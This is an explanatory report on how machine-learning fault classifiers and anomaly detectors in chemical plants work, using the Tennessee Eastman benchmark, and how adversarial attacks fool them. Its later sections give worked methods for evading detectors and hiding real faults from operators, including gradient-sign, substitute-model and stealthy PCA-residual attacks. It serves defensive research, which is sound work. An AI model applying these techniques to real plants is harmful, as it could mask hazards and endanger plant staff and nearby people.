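# Security vulnerabilities of machine-learning models in industrial process monitoring and predictive maintenance

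## What do machine-learning models do in a chemical plant?

Chemical plants make fuels, plastics, fertilisers and other bulk materials by reacting, heating, cooling and separating fluids, often for months without a break. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, levels and flows, and automatic controllers use those readings to keep the process steady. Machine-learning models, which learn their rules from past data instead of having engineers write them, use the same readings to detect abnormal conditions, identify likely faults, estimate what the product contains, or predict when a pump will need repair. A monitoring model is any learned model that analyses plant data and informs operators, engineers or maintenance staff.

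The quality of that advice depends on the data and software behind it, both of which somebody could alter. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other US and allied agencies, lists manipulation of AI data, models and deployment software among the known risks. The possible entry points for tampering depend on the route a reading takes through the plant.

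### From the sensor to the control room

A sensor in a chemical plant might measure the temperature in a reactor, the vessel where the chemical reaction happens. A controller, a small dedicated computer, compares the reading with a target value (the setpoint) and opens or closes a cooling-water valve accordingly. The reading also appears on a screen in the control room, where an alarm sounds if it crosses a limit. A copy goes to the historian, a database that stores the plant's measurements over time and often supplies data to its models. A monitoring model processes that copy together with many other measurements and sends its output to the operator's screen or to the people who plan maintenance.

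Engineers describe this chain with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's systems into levels, from physical equipment at level 0 to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Levels 0 to 3 contain the operational technology, meaning the computers, networks and devices that measure and control physical equipment. The guidance from CISA and its partners lists typical uses of AI at each level.

| Purdue level | What is there | What happens to the reactor temperature | Use of learned models |
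|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | The sensor measures it | Source of data for the models |
| 1 | Local controllers | A controller compares it with the setpoint and moves the valve | Small pre-trained models, for example for local anomaly detection |
| 2 | Supervisory control systems and operator screens | Operators read it and receive alarms | Early signs of equipment trouble |
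| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian | The historian stores it | Predictive maintenance; recommendations to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Analysts work with exported copies | Workflow optimisation; joint analysis of plant and business data |

Predictive maintenance, at level 3, means scheduling maintenance by a machine's estimated condition instead of by the calendar.

The level matters for security because a model high in the chain works on data that several devices have already handled. If someone alters values in the historian, the model receives false data while the controller still uses the true temperature. Altering the reading at the sensor gives both the false value, and the controller moves a valve in response. Some data also leave the site. IoT Analytics, a market-research firm, describes wireless sensors that maintenance teams bolt onto machines to send vibration,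 temperature and magnetic-field readings to the cloud for analysis.

### Anomaly detectors

Fault detection and diagnosis is the task of deciding whether a process is abnormal and, if so, which fault is present. An anomaly detector handles the first half. It is a model trained on normal operation that raises an alarm when new data depart from it, and in most designs it works with a residual, the difference between a measurement x and the value x̂ that the model expected:

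r = x − x̂

The detector combines the residuals of all its measurements into one number and compares that number with an alarm threshold.

The classical method is principal component analysis (PCA). Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, dates the standard procedure to the early 1990s and notes that plants still use it. PCA relies on the fact that readings in a plant rarely move independently. When the feed rate rises, for example, levels, flows and cooling demand tend to follow. The method first subtracts each measurement's normal average and divides by its normal spread, which puts all measurements on a common scale as standardised values z. It then finds the few directions, or principal components, along which normal data vary most. A new sample's position along each component is its score t. The model rebuilds an approximation ẑ of the sample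 from the scores alone.

Two statistics follow. With a retained components and m measurements, they are:

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + … + tₐ²/λₐ

Q = (z₁ − ẑ₁)² + (z₂ − ẑ₂)² + … + (zₘ − ẑₘ)²

Here λ is the variance of each score in normal operation. Hotelling's T² measures how far the plant has moved along its usual patterns. Q, also called the squared prediction error, is the sum of the squared residuals and measures how far the plant's readings depart from those patterns.

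An invented example shows how T² and Q differ. Suppose two neighbouring temperatures normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8, and the model keeps one component, their shared movement. In standardised units, that component has a variance of 1.8, leaving 0.2 outside the model. If both temperatures rise by three standard deviations, T² reaches 10 against a normal average of 1, while Q stays at zero because the temperatures still move together. If one rises by 1.5 standard deviations and the other falls by 1.5, T² is zero but Q reaches 4.5 against a normal average of 0.2, even though neither temperature would look odd by itself. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) treats the two charts as complementary and recommends using them together.

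A realistic model works the same way but is larger. Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, fitted one to a simulated acetone plant, using 42 inputs and 3,040 samples of normal operation taken every 30 seconds. They kept 23 components, which accounted for 95.6% of the variance. Eight of the inputs were controller outputs, included so that the model would detect a controller making unusually large corrections even when the temperature or pressure it controlled stayed on target.

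The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and missed deviations. *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) sets it as a quantile, the value below which a chosen share of normal samples falls, using data held back from training. The remaining share is the expected false-alarm rate. For a detector that decides every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, Blakely calculates that a rate of 0.1% means about three false alarms a day, and 1% means about 29. When researchers fix this rate in advance and measure a detector's performance at it, they call it a false-alarm budget. A tighter budget gives operators fewer false alarms but raises the threshold, so larger deviations can go undetected.

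Newer detectors replace PCA's straight-line relationships with neural networks, which can represent curved ones. Agarwal, Tamer and Budman (2021), in *Explainability*, describe an autoencoder as an encoder that compresses the measurements into a few internal numbers, h = f(Wx + b), and a decoder that expands them again, x̂ = g(Vh + c). Training adjusts the weights W and V and the offsets b and c until the average squared residual on the training data is small. Unfamiliar data then usually produce a larger residual. A forecaster instead predicts the present from the recent past, x̂ₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, …, xₜ₋ₖ), and measures how far the plant departs from the prediction. According to Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, reconstruction relies on which sensors predict each other within the same stretch of time,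 while forecasting relies on which sensors lead others.

All these detectors depend on a definition of normal operation. Ammar Khodja and colleagues point out that a plant that changes its operating conditions needs a wide definition, and that moderate faults can then fall within it and go undetected.

### Classifiers, soft sensors and remaining useful life

A fault classifier takes over once something is wrong. Its input is a window of recent data, V variables over T time steps, and its output is a probability for each fault in a fixed list. The network first computes a score o for each entry, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

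p(fault c) = exp(o_c) / [exp(o₁) + exp(o₂) + … + exp(o_k)]

Because the formula makes the probabilities of the k known conditions add up to one, the model labels a fault that never occurred in the training data as one that did. Historical data seldom cover rare faults, so Li, Atoui and Li (2025) built a model that can reject unseen faults as unknown (*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation*).

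A soft sensor estimates a quantity that is slow to measure, such as composition, from easier measurements: ŷ = f(x₁, …, xₘ). According to *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026), online instruments in industry typically cover only temperature, pressure, level and sometimes flow. But customers pay for composition, which a laboratory or an analyser may take minutes or hours to report. When the true value y arrives, the residual y − ŷ gives the estimate's error. Operators may simply read the estimate, but a controller may also act on it, in which case an error in the model directly affects the process.

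For machines, the quantity of interest is the remaining useful life, the predicted time until a machine or part fails. If a bearing will fail at time t_F, its remaining life at time t is

RUL(t) = t_F − t

Nobody knows in advance when a machine will fail, so the model estimates the time remaining from vibration, temperature, load and similar signals. It learns from records of machines that ran until they failed. These records are scarce because plants try to repair machines before they fail.

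### How widely plants use them

Estimates of adoption depend on what counts as machine learning. Process plants have used PCA charts for decades, and PTQ's *Q2 2026 Issue* (2026), from the refining trade press, describes predictive monitoring of rotating equipment such as pumps and compressors as nothing new. More recent forms of AI are much less established. IoT Analytics surveyed 120 senior staff at process manufacturers for a report published in May 2026. Of the companies, 88% used smart sensors and 78% used advanced process control, software that coordinates many control loops, while 38% were still exploring AI to optimise operations. The firm's analysts describe actual AI deployment as low and cite cost as one obstacle.

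Chemical Processing's *How AI and Machine Learning Are Transforming Plant Maintenance and Operations* cites a 2025 Verdantix survey in which 84% of companies planned to spend more on maintenance, most of them for production optimisation and predictive maintenance. The survey covered plans rather than actual spending and was not confined to chemical companies. Neither set of figures counts monitoring models separately, so the share of plants that run, say, a neural anomaly detector is unknown. It is safer to assume that a plant picked at random uses the older statistical models.

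### The layers between a disturbance and an accident

A wrong output from a monitoring model does not by itself burst a vessel. Plants place several protection layers, independent safeguards, between a disturbance and an accident. In the order in which they normally act, they are:

1. Basic process control, which holds temperatures, pressures, levels and flows near their setpoints.
2. Alarms and the operator's response to them.
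3. The safety instrumented system: separate sensors, logic and valves that bring the process to a safe state when it passes a limit.
4. Relief devices, such as valves that open at a set pressure and let fluid out to a safe place.
5. Containment, such as walls and drains that keep escaped material from spreading.

Monitoring models mainly inform the operator, who belongs to the second layer. A soft sensor that feeds a controller also affects the first layer. The safety instrumented system, the relief devices and the containment should work without any of these models.

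Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, notes that control-room staff still handle most abnormal situations once a disturbance exceeds what the automatic controls can manage. Engineers set alarm limits inside the safety system's trip limits so that staff have some time to act. A monitoring model is useful largely because it gives them more time, and an attack on the model can take that extra time away.

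The simulated acetone plant of Vyas and Mercangöz shows why the third layer needs its own measurements. One of its faults makes the reactor's pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. A controller that keeps this reading at its normal 3.0 bar would let the true pressure climb towards 4.2 bar. The safety logic uses the true pressure instead, and at 4.0 bar it stops the heating and opens the vents. Vyas and Mercangöz chose these limits for their simulation, not as settings for a real plant. They also model a fault that independent sensors cannot fix, in which the logic correctly signals a valve to open but a mechanical problem keeps it from opening fully. The risk of an actual release depends on how several layers can fail together.

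### The Tennessee Eastman process

Most experiments on monitoring models, and on attacks against them, use one simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process. James Downs and Ernest Vogel presented it at a meeting of chemical engineers in 1990 to give academics a problem with the difficulties that people in industry face, according to *Self-Optimizing Control of a Large-Scale Plant* (Larsson, Hestetun and colleagues). Downs and Vogel published the description in *A plant-wide industrial process control problem* (1993) and offered the code on request.

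The plant turns four gases, labelled A, C, D and E, into two liquid products, G and H:

A + C + D → G

A + C + E → H

Two side reactions produce an unwanted byproduct, F. All the reactions give off heat, so the reactor needs constant cooling. The plant has five main units: a reactor, where the gases react; a condenser, which cools what leaves the reactor; a separator, which splits liquid from vapour; a compressor, which returns unreacted gas to the reactor; and a stripper, which removes leftover reactants from the liquid product. Because gas is returned to the reactor, problems in one unit spread to the others. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026) point out in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* that the process is also unstable without control.

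The simulator supplies 41 measurements. Of these, 22 are continuous readings, such as pressure, temperature, level and flow, and 19 are compositions that arrive only every 6 to 15 minutes and with a delay. A controller can adjust 12 manipulated variables, which are 11 valves and the speed of the reactor's stirrer. The simulation shuts down if reactor pressure passes 3,000 kPa above atmospheric, if reactor temperature passes 175 °C, or if the liquid in certain vessels leaves its permitted range. *Combining SHAP and Causal Analysis for Interpretable Fault Detection in Industrial Processes* (2025) lists a base case in which the reactor runs at 2,705 kPa and 120.4 °C, leaving a pressure margin of only 295 kPa. Larsson and colleagues report that operation is cheapest at the highest reactor pressure the operating constraints allow, so minimizing cost narrows this margin further.

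The original version includes 20 faults, among them sticking valves, sudden changes in the feed, random variation in cooling-water temperature and a slow drift in the reaction. One of them, the loss of feed A, shows why multivariate models are useful. Lippi and colleagues simulated it ten times. The controllers masked the fault, so the responses of reactor pressure and of the cooling-water valve, each examined separately, stayed within the band that covers 95% of normal behaviour. In a PCA model of the same runs, Q rose, while T² overlapped with its values in normal operation. The fault is serious even though it is hard to see in single variables. In the simulated data that *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis* (2026) uses, the run with this fault ended about seven hours after onset because the plant had violated its shutdown limits.

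Researchers rely on the simulator because, unlike in a working plant, they can cause any fault as often as they like, they know the exact minute it began, and nobody gets hurt. One widely used dataset holds 500 simulated runs of 48 hours for each of the 20 faults. *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (Montesuma, Mulas and colleagues, 2023) describes a later dataset of 84,000 single-fault runs, with 28 faults in six modes of operation. Three decades of shared use also make results easier to compare, although studies don't always include the same faults. Agarwal and colleagues report that their best network detected 96.43% of cases correctly and named the fault in 88.41%, but of the 20 faults, they left out three that others had found nearly impossible to observe.

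A detection method's performance on the simulated Tennessee Eastman process is a poor guide to its performance in a real plant. Blakely cites a benchmark by Hartung and colleagues that ran thirty methods on the simulator and on two continuously operated pilot plants. Average scores on the pilot-plant data were far below those researchers commonly publish for the simulator.

### The vocabulary of attacks

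Studies of attacks on these models use terms from the wider field of machine-learning security. An evasion attack changes a trained model's inputs to make its output wrong, for instance by slightly shifting a few temperature readings. A poisoning attack changes training data so that the resulting model is wrong in a way the attacker wants. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its internal weights, while a black-box attacker knows only its inputs and outputs.

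An attacker may want any of four wrong outputs. A missed fault leaves operators without a warning while the process deteriorates. A false alarm can cause a needless shutdown, and according to CISA and its partners, repeated alarm errors distract operators and lead to further mistakes. A wrong diagnosis sends people to the wrong equipment. For example, if a classifier mistook a sticking cooling valve for warm cooling water (both are Tennessee Eastman faults), they would check the water supply while the valve kept sticking. A wrong maintenance date can make the plant pay to replace a sound part too early, or come so late that the machine fails in service.

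## How can small changes in sensor readings fool a fault classifier?

A fault classifier reports the condition on its list with the highest estimated probability, so an evasion attack succeeds once a wrong condition gets a higher probability than the right one. If the two probabilities are nearly equal, a slight change in the sensor readings can be enough, provided the attacker knows which way to move each reading.

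### The gradient-sign attack

Attackers can work out those directions with the same calculus that engineers use to train the network. Training relies on a loss function, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability p(y) that the network gives to the correct label y:

l(f(x), y) = −log p(y)

A probability of 0.9 for the right fault gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change. In training, engineers follow the slopes for the network's weights and adjust the weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone, takes the slopes for the inputs and changes the inputs to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step:

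x′ = x + ε · sign[∇ₓ l(f(x), y)]

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every reading moves up or down by the same amount, ε. On standardised data, ε is measured in standard deviations.

The iterated form, projected gradient descent, takes several smaller steps of size α and recalculates the slopes after each one:

x′ᵢ₊₁ = Clip_ε{ x′ᵢ + α · sign[∇ₓ l(f(x′ᵢ), y)] }

Clip keeps every reading within ε of its original value. Recalculating the slopes at each step helps because they change as the readings change. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Beyond the Image Domain*, describe the one-step method as fast but weak and the iterated one as much stronger. Both methods come from research on image recognition.

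An invented example shows why tiny shifts can matter. Suppose a classifier separates one fault from normal operation with a linear score, s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where a positive score means "fault". It uses 52 sensors over 32 time steps, which makes 52 × 32 = 1,664 inputs. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and the attacker may shift each input by 0.015 standard deviations. If each shift goes against the sign of its weight, all the small effects add up:

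1,664 × 0.05 × 0.015 ≈ 1.25

Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and their typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√1,664 × 0.05 × 0.015 ≈ 0.03

With two conditions, the softmax formula gives the fault a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the score. A sample with a score of 1 therefore has a fault probability of 73%. The aligned shifts lower the score to −0.25 and the probability to 44%, so the label changes to "normal", while random shifts leave the probability close to 73%. A sample with a score of 3 keeps its label even under the aligned attack, because its probability only drops from 95% to 85%. The attack also depends on how many inputs the attacker controls. An attacker who altered a single sensor at all 32 time steps would have to shift its readings by 0.78 standard deviations to have the same effect.

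For small enough changes in its inputs, a neural network behaves almost like a linear model, with the slope of the output with respect to each input acting as that input's weight.

### Six attacks on the simulated plant

Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, ran both methods and four others on the Tennessee Eastman process. They used simulated runs of 28 faults and gave three networks a window of 32 successive samples of 52 variables, the same 1,664 inputs as in the example. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) takes the window as one long list, a gated recurrent unit (GRU) network processes the samples in order and carries a memory forward, and a temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides small filters along the time axis. Their accuracy on unaltered data was 0.89, 0.91 and 0.90, respectively.

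The baseline was random noise, which raises or lowers each input by ε with equal probability. Among the more elaborate attacks, DeepFool moves the input in steps towards the nearest boundary with a wrong label, and the Carlini–Wagner attack balances keeping the change small against producing a wrong answer. The last attack uses a substitute model. The table gives the accuracy of the undefended networks at three attack sizes, measured in standard deviations.

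| Attack | Accuracy at 0.015 (MLP / GRU / TCN) | Accuracy at 0.06 (MLP / GRU / TCN) | Accuracy at 0.30 (MLP / GRU / TCN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.89 / 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.76 / 0.54 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.40 / 0.42 |
| Gradient sign, one step | 0.60 / 0.55 / 0.57 | 0.51 / 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.46 / 0.30 / 0.31 |
| Gradient sign, iterated | 0.54 / 0.53 / 0.55 | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.42 | 0.46 / 0.14 / 0.29 |
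| DeepFool | 0.61 / 0.50 / 0.57 | 0.40 / 0.41 / 0.48 | 0.24 / 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.61 / 0.54 / 0.58 | 0.40 / 0.45 / 0.43 | 0.24 / 0.22 / 0.19 |
| Gradient sign through a substitute | 0.65 / 0.71 / 0.62 | 0.50 / 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.31 / 0.28 / 0.33 |

The contrast between aligned and random shifts from the invented example is clearest in the smallest attack, at 0.015 standard deviations. Random noise of that size hardly affects the networks, while a single gradient step of the same size reduces their accuracy by about a third.

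When the changes to the readings are larger, part of the lost accuracy doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, because random noise of 0.06 standard deviations is enough to lower the GRU network's accuracy from 0.91 to 0.54. A network this sensitive to noise might also fail if an instrument became slightly noisier with age. Pozdnyakov and colleagues could restore much of the lost accuracy with various defences, though these usually lowered accuracy on clean data somewhat.

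The iterated attack brings the MLP down only to 0.46, while the substitute attack brings it down to 0.31 with less information. An attacker with full knowledge could also use the substitute attack, so 0.46 cannot be the worst case for that network. The published MLP figures for DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner are identical at all eleven sizes, which may be a copying error.

All six attacks can alter every variable at every time step, and they calculate the changes separately for each window. In a live plant, the same reading appears in 32 successive windows. An attack may need a higher value for that reading in one window and a lower value in the next, but a falsified sensor sends each value only once. The best change to an early reading also depends on later readings, which do not exist yet. An attacker who controlled the software that assembles the windows could avoid both problems by altering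 each window once it was complete. The benchmark overstates what any other attacker could do. As Zizzo and colleagues point out, an attacker who doesn't know how the process will evolve can only pick the best change for the next moment.

### Attacks through a substitute model

An attacker normally needs the network's weights to calculate slopes. An attacker who doesn't have the weights can collect inputs and the target's corresponding outputs, train a substitute network to imitate the target, and calculate the shifts on the substitute. Shifts that fool the substitute often fool the target too.

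In the benchmark, the substitute model was always an MLP, whichever network it imitated. The substitute attack was weaker than the direct gradient step at a perturbation size of 0.015 standard deviations, but the two were nearly equal in strength at 0.06. Pozdnyakov and colleagues consider the substitute attack the easiest of their attacks to carry out and potentially the most dangerous.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), who worked with bearing vibration data in *Black-box adversarial examples via frequency distortion against fault diagnosis systems*, agree that substitute models are the realistic route, because companies usually run diagnosis models on protected servers. But a substitute is harder to build for a real plant than for a benchmark, because the attacker has little chance to experiment. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial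 Control Systems* (2019) rules out trial inputs because each one might raise an alarm. Recorded data would avoid that risk, but the attacker would need a long record of both the plant's readings and the model's outputs. That record would have to include faults, which are much scarcer in a plant's history than in a simulator.

### Changing a single variable

In *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022) changed only one variable per sample, because an intruder is more likely to control one instrument than all of them. Each sample held 52 Tennessee Eastman variables, scaled to between 0 and 1, and the classifier had to label it as one of 21 faults or normal operation. Their black-box attack tries variables one at a time and checks the classifier's output until the label changes.

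Zhuo and colleagues could make a deep neural network mislabel 36.5% of the samples it had classified correctly when they altered the variable by at most 10% of its scaled value. With a limit of 20%, the share rose to 62.6%. The network classified only 75.8% of unaltered samples correctly, so its overall accuracy fell to about 48% and 28%, respectively. Two older types of classifier were harder to fool, but their accuracy on unaltered samples was only 56% to 57%.

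An attacker who controlled only one particular sensor could do no better than these rates and would probably do much worse. The search can change a different variable for each sample, and it counts a success if changing any one of the 52 fools the classifier.

The researchers explain their results geometrically. A classifier divides the space of possible readings into regions, one for each label, and a small change in the readings can move a sample near a border into another region. The faults that were easiest to disguise were mostly those the network already classified poorly. One was fault 15, a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water, which some other studies leave out because it barely changes the data. Part of the attack's success rate therefore reflects the classifier's existing weakness on these faults.

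Analysts often plot process data as dots on a two- or three-dimensional chart, where an altered sample might stand out. To make altered samples harder to spot, the researchers first tried changing the variables that have the least effect on such a chart. This cut the average displacement of the altered dots on a PCA chart from 0.11 to 0.007.

### Hiding a fault or confusing two faults

Which wrong label appears matters a great deal to control-room operators. When Zhuo and colleagues attacked samples of fault 4, 69% of the wrong labels were fault 11. In Downs and Vogel's list, fault 4 is a sudden change in the temperature of the reactor's cooling water, and fault 11 is random variation in that temperature. An operator would check the cooling water in either case, but would not check anything if the label had changed to "normal".

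The benchmark by Pozdnyakov and colleagues can't distinguish hidden faults, false alarms and mix-ups between similar faults, because its attacks succeed with any wrong label and it reports only overall accuracy. A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.55 could come from any one of these errors or a mixture of them.

Perales Gómez, Fernández Maimó and colleagues (2022), in a study led from the University of Murcia titled *A Methodology for Evaluating the Robustness of Anomaly Detectors to Adversarial Attacks*, aimed every attack at the label "normal". Despite the title, their two models are classifiers trained on labelled faults. One is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, a recurrent design similar to the GRU, and the other is a convolutional network. Each processed windows of five time steps and had 17 Tennessee Eastman faults to recognise. An iterated gradient-sign attack moved each sample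 towards "normal" in steps of 0.005 standard deviations, stopping when the label changed or after 100 steps.

To compare the models, the researchers used a measure called empirical robustness. For each successful attack it divides the size of the change by the size of the original sample:

ER = average of ‖x′ − x‖ / ‖x‖

The double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. A higher value means the attacker had to change the sample more. The median was 0.601 for the LSTM network and 1.110 for the convolutional network, which the paper describes as perturbations of 60% and 111% of the original sample.

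These percentages compare the size of the change with the length of the standardised sample, not with the raw readings. For example, an invented sample with two standardised values, 0.3 and 0.4, has a length of 0.5, so shifting the first value by 0.3 gives a ratio of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, or 60%. If that value is a temperature with a mean of 120 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, the shift is 0.6 °C, or about 0.5% of the reading. In the study, no input could move by more than 100 × 0.005 = 0.5 standard deviations.

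It is unclear whether the convolutional network is safer than the LSTM network. The attack caused the convolutional network to misclassify about 3.0 million of its 4.0 million abnormal test samples as normal, compared with 2.65 million for the LSTM network. A model can be fooled more often and still score higher on empirical robustness, because that measure covers only successful attacks. The two networks also differed in size and training, so it is hard to say what caused the difference.

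Perales Gómez and colleagues excluded successes in which altering the data also appeared to undo the attack. For example, an attacker might close a water valve to cut off supply, then alter the data until the valve is open again. The model then classifies the sample as normal, but the water is flowing and the attack has achieved nothing. To filter out such cases, they passed each altered sample to two other models and discarded it if both classified it as normal. This removed about 15% of the successes against the convolutional network and 10% of those against the LSTM network. These figures depend on the two filtering models, which were less accurate than the classifiers under test.

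The argument holds if the altered values are real valve commands. But if an attacker falsifies only the copy of the data that the model receives, the fault in the plant continues however normal the copy looks. The samples that hide the fault best are then those that every model classifies as normal, and the filter removes them.

### What counts as a small change in a plant

The studies measure "small" in different units, so their percentages can't be compared directly. We can instead convert the changes to degrees on the invented thermometer, which has a mean of 120 °C, a standard deviation of 2 °C and recorded values from 110 to 130 °C. The smallest attack in the benchmark changes the reading by 0.03 °C, and the largest by 0.6 °C. In the one-variable attack, a 10% change applies to the scaled value, which is 0.5 at 120 °C, so the reading changes by 1 °C. At 128 °C it changes by 1.8 °C. The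 one-variable attack therefore needs a change more than thirty times as large as the smallest one in the benchmark.

A shift of 0.03 °C is well below the error of an ordinary industrial thermometer, and no operator would notice it. It would also be hard to detect with statistical checks. For example, if a PCA model of 52 standardised variables leaves 5% of the variance unexplained, its Q statistic averages 52 × 0.05 = 2.6 in normal operation. Shifting every variable by 0.015 adds at most 52 × 0.015² ≈ 0.01 to that average, provided the shifts are unrelated to the normal residuals. Shifts of 0.30 could add up to 4.7, which would be much easier to detect. Pozdnyakov and colleagues chose 0.30 as their upper limit because they thought an attack should escape both people and automatic defences, but they did not test whether changes of that size would.

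Physical laws also constrain larger changes. What flows into a vessel must flow out or accumulate, and neighbouring temperatures tend to move together. The basic gradient-sign formula does not account for these links and may raise one of two neighbouring temperatures while lowering the other. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) reports that after the researchers added one more feature to their detector, the altered input that fooled it no longer caused the underflow the attacker wanted. They think the likely reasons are physical laws, the continuity of signals and the control logic, but caution that they tested only the attacks in their dataset.

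Attackers can include the same physical links between readings in their calculations. *ConAML* (2020) does this for a power grid, where the measurements must satisfy exact equations, and for a water-treatment system, where they must satisfy inequalities. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) reports that such constraints strongly resist attacks that ignore them, but not attacks designed to satisfy them. Attackers who must keep readings physically consistent have a harder task and need to know more about the process, but they can still succeed.

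### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

More recent work has moved towards attacks that change fewer inputs and towards real machines. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (2026) describes attacks that change between one and ten of 102 inputs, each by no more than one standard deviation, and need no gradients. The attacks target networks that replace simulations of heat and flow in nuclear systems, so the results do not apply directly to fault classifiers.

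In their review of the field, *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) report that Shaik and colleagues (2025) also made LSTM and GRU networks mistake one fault for another, using both white-box and black-box attacks in a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process.

Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues experimented on one of ten large working fans in a Greek fibre factory. During scheduled downtime they introduced five physical disturbances, including a misaligned sensor, loose bolts and an unbalanced rotor, and then recorded how four neural networks classified the fan's condition. They report that even minor disturbances can significantly reduce diagnostic accuracy. Because the sensors measured real changes in the signals, the result does not depend on whether anyone could inject altered data. But some of the disturbances are hard to tell from genuine faults.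 The team's earlier work lists an unbalanced impeller among the faults that the networks should detect, so a network that raises an alarm over an unbalanced rotor may be correct.

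## How can an attack stay hidden from an anomaly detector?

An anomaly detector compares readings with normal operation, not with a list of faults. To avoid its alarm, an attacker has to send false readings that are consistent with each other in the way normal readings are. A stealthy attack is one designed to keep every monitored residual below its alarm threshold.

### False readings that agree with each other

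Suppose two thermometers measure the same vessel. Each reading has a standard deviation of 1, and the two nearly always agree, with a correlation of 0.99. A PCA model keeps one component, which captures their shared movement.

If an attacker raises one thermometer's reading by 2, the model's best reconstruction is a rise of 1 in both readings. That leaves residuals of +1 and −1, with a combined size of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The combined size is normally around 0.1, so the alarm sounds. If the attacker raises both readings by 2, the model reconstructs them exactly and the residual is zero. Only T² rises, to about 4, which is below the limit of 6.6 that 99% of normal samples stay under. Starting from average readings, the attacker can move one reading by only 0.36 before Q passes its own 99% limit, but can move both by about 2.6 before T² passes its limit.

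An attacker can use the same arithmetic to hide a real fault. If the fault raises both temperatures by 5, T² rises to about 25, but subtracting 3 from both readings brings it back to 4.

With more sensors, the residuals of a PCA model are

r = (I − PPᵀ)z

where z is the list of standardised readings, the columns of P are the retained components, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves z as it is. Adding a list of false shifts d to the readings changes the residuals by (I − PPᵀ)d. This change is zero whenever d is a combination of the retained components. The acetone-plant model of Vyas and Mercangöz has 42 inputs and 23 components, so there are 23 independent directions in which an attacker could shift the readings without changing Q at all. In those directions only T² limits the size of the shift.

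An attacker who controls only some of the inputs has far fewer shifts to choose from, because the shift must be zero in all the others. Each untouched input adds one equation that the shift must satisfy, so a residual of exactly zero generally requires altering at least 42 − 23 + 1 = 20 inputs. Small groups of closely related sensors, such as the two thermometers, are an exception. An attacker can also stay hidden while altering fewer inputs because the alarm threshold allows some residual.

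### The attacker's optimisation problem

How far can an attacker push one important reading without raising an alarm? Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned this question into an optimisation problem. Their detector predicts a sensor's reading from the other sensors and raises an alarm if the residual exceeds a threshold τ. The attacker knows the whole system and wants to make a critical reading c as low as possible, for instance so that a controller heats a vessel that is already hot enough:

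minimise ỹ_c, subject to

|ỹ_s − f_s(all other readings)| ≤ τ_s for every sensor s with a detector

|ỹ_s − y_s| ≤ η_s for every sensor s

at most B sensors altered

Here y is the true reading, ỹ is the reading after the attack, f is the prediction, and η is a limit on how much the attacker may change a sensor's reading. Raising a critical reading works the same way.

Three thermometers in one vessel show how these conditions interact. Suppose that all three normally agree, and that the detector predicts each reading as the average of the other two and raises an alarm when a reading differs from its prediction by more than 0.5 °C. An attacker who controls one thermometer can lower its reading by up to 0.5 °C without detection. Controlling a second raises that limit only to 0.67 °C, with the second reading lowered by 0.33 °C. Lowering either one further would make the third, untouched thermometer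 look too high. An attacker who controls all three can lower the readings together by any amount, unless another check, such as a range limit, catches the change.

Ghafouri and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without the computing time growing explosively as sensors are added. Choosing the sensors is one source of difficulty, because there are 749,398 ways to pick five of the 41 Tennessee Eastman measurements, and the value of altering one sensor depends on which others the attacker alters. The proof converts a problem known to be hard, finding a large set of points in a network with no two of them linked, into an attack on a detector. It uses artificial predictors designed for the proof, so it doesn't show that ordinary detectors are hard to attack. An attacker also needs only a solution that does enough damage, not the best one.

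For linear predictors, standard software can solve the problem. Each sensor gets a switch α, which is 1 if the attacker alters it and 0 if not, and its shift δ must satisfy

|δ_s| ≤ M·α_s, with α₁ + α₂ + … + α_d ≤ B

where M is a large number and d the number of sensors. (The paper prints the first condition without the absolute-value signs, which would leave downward shifts outside the sensor limit. This is presumably a slip.) All the conditions are then linear apart from the switches, which makes the task a mixed-integer linear program.

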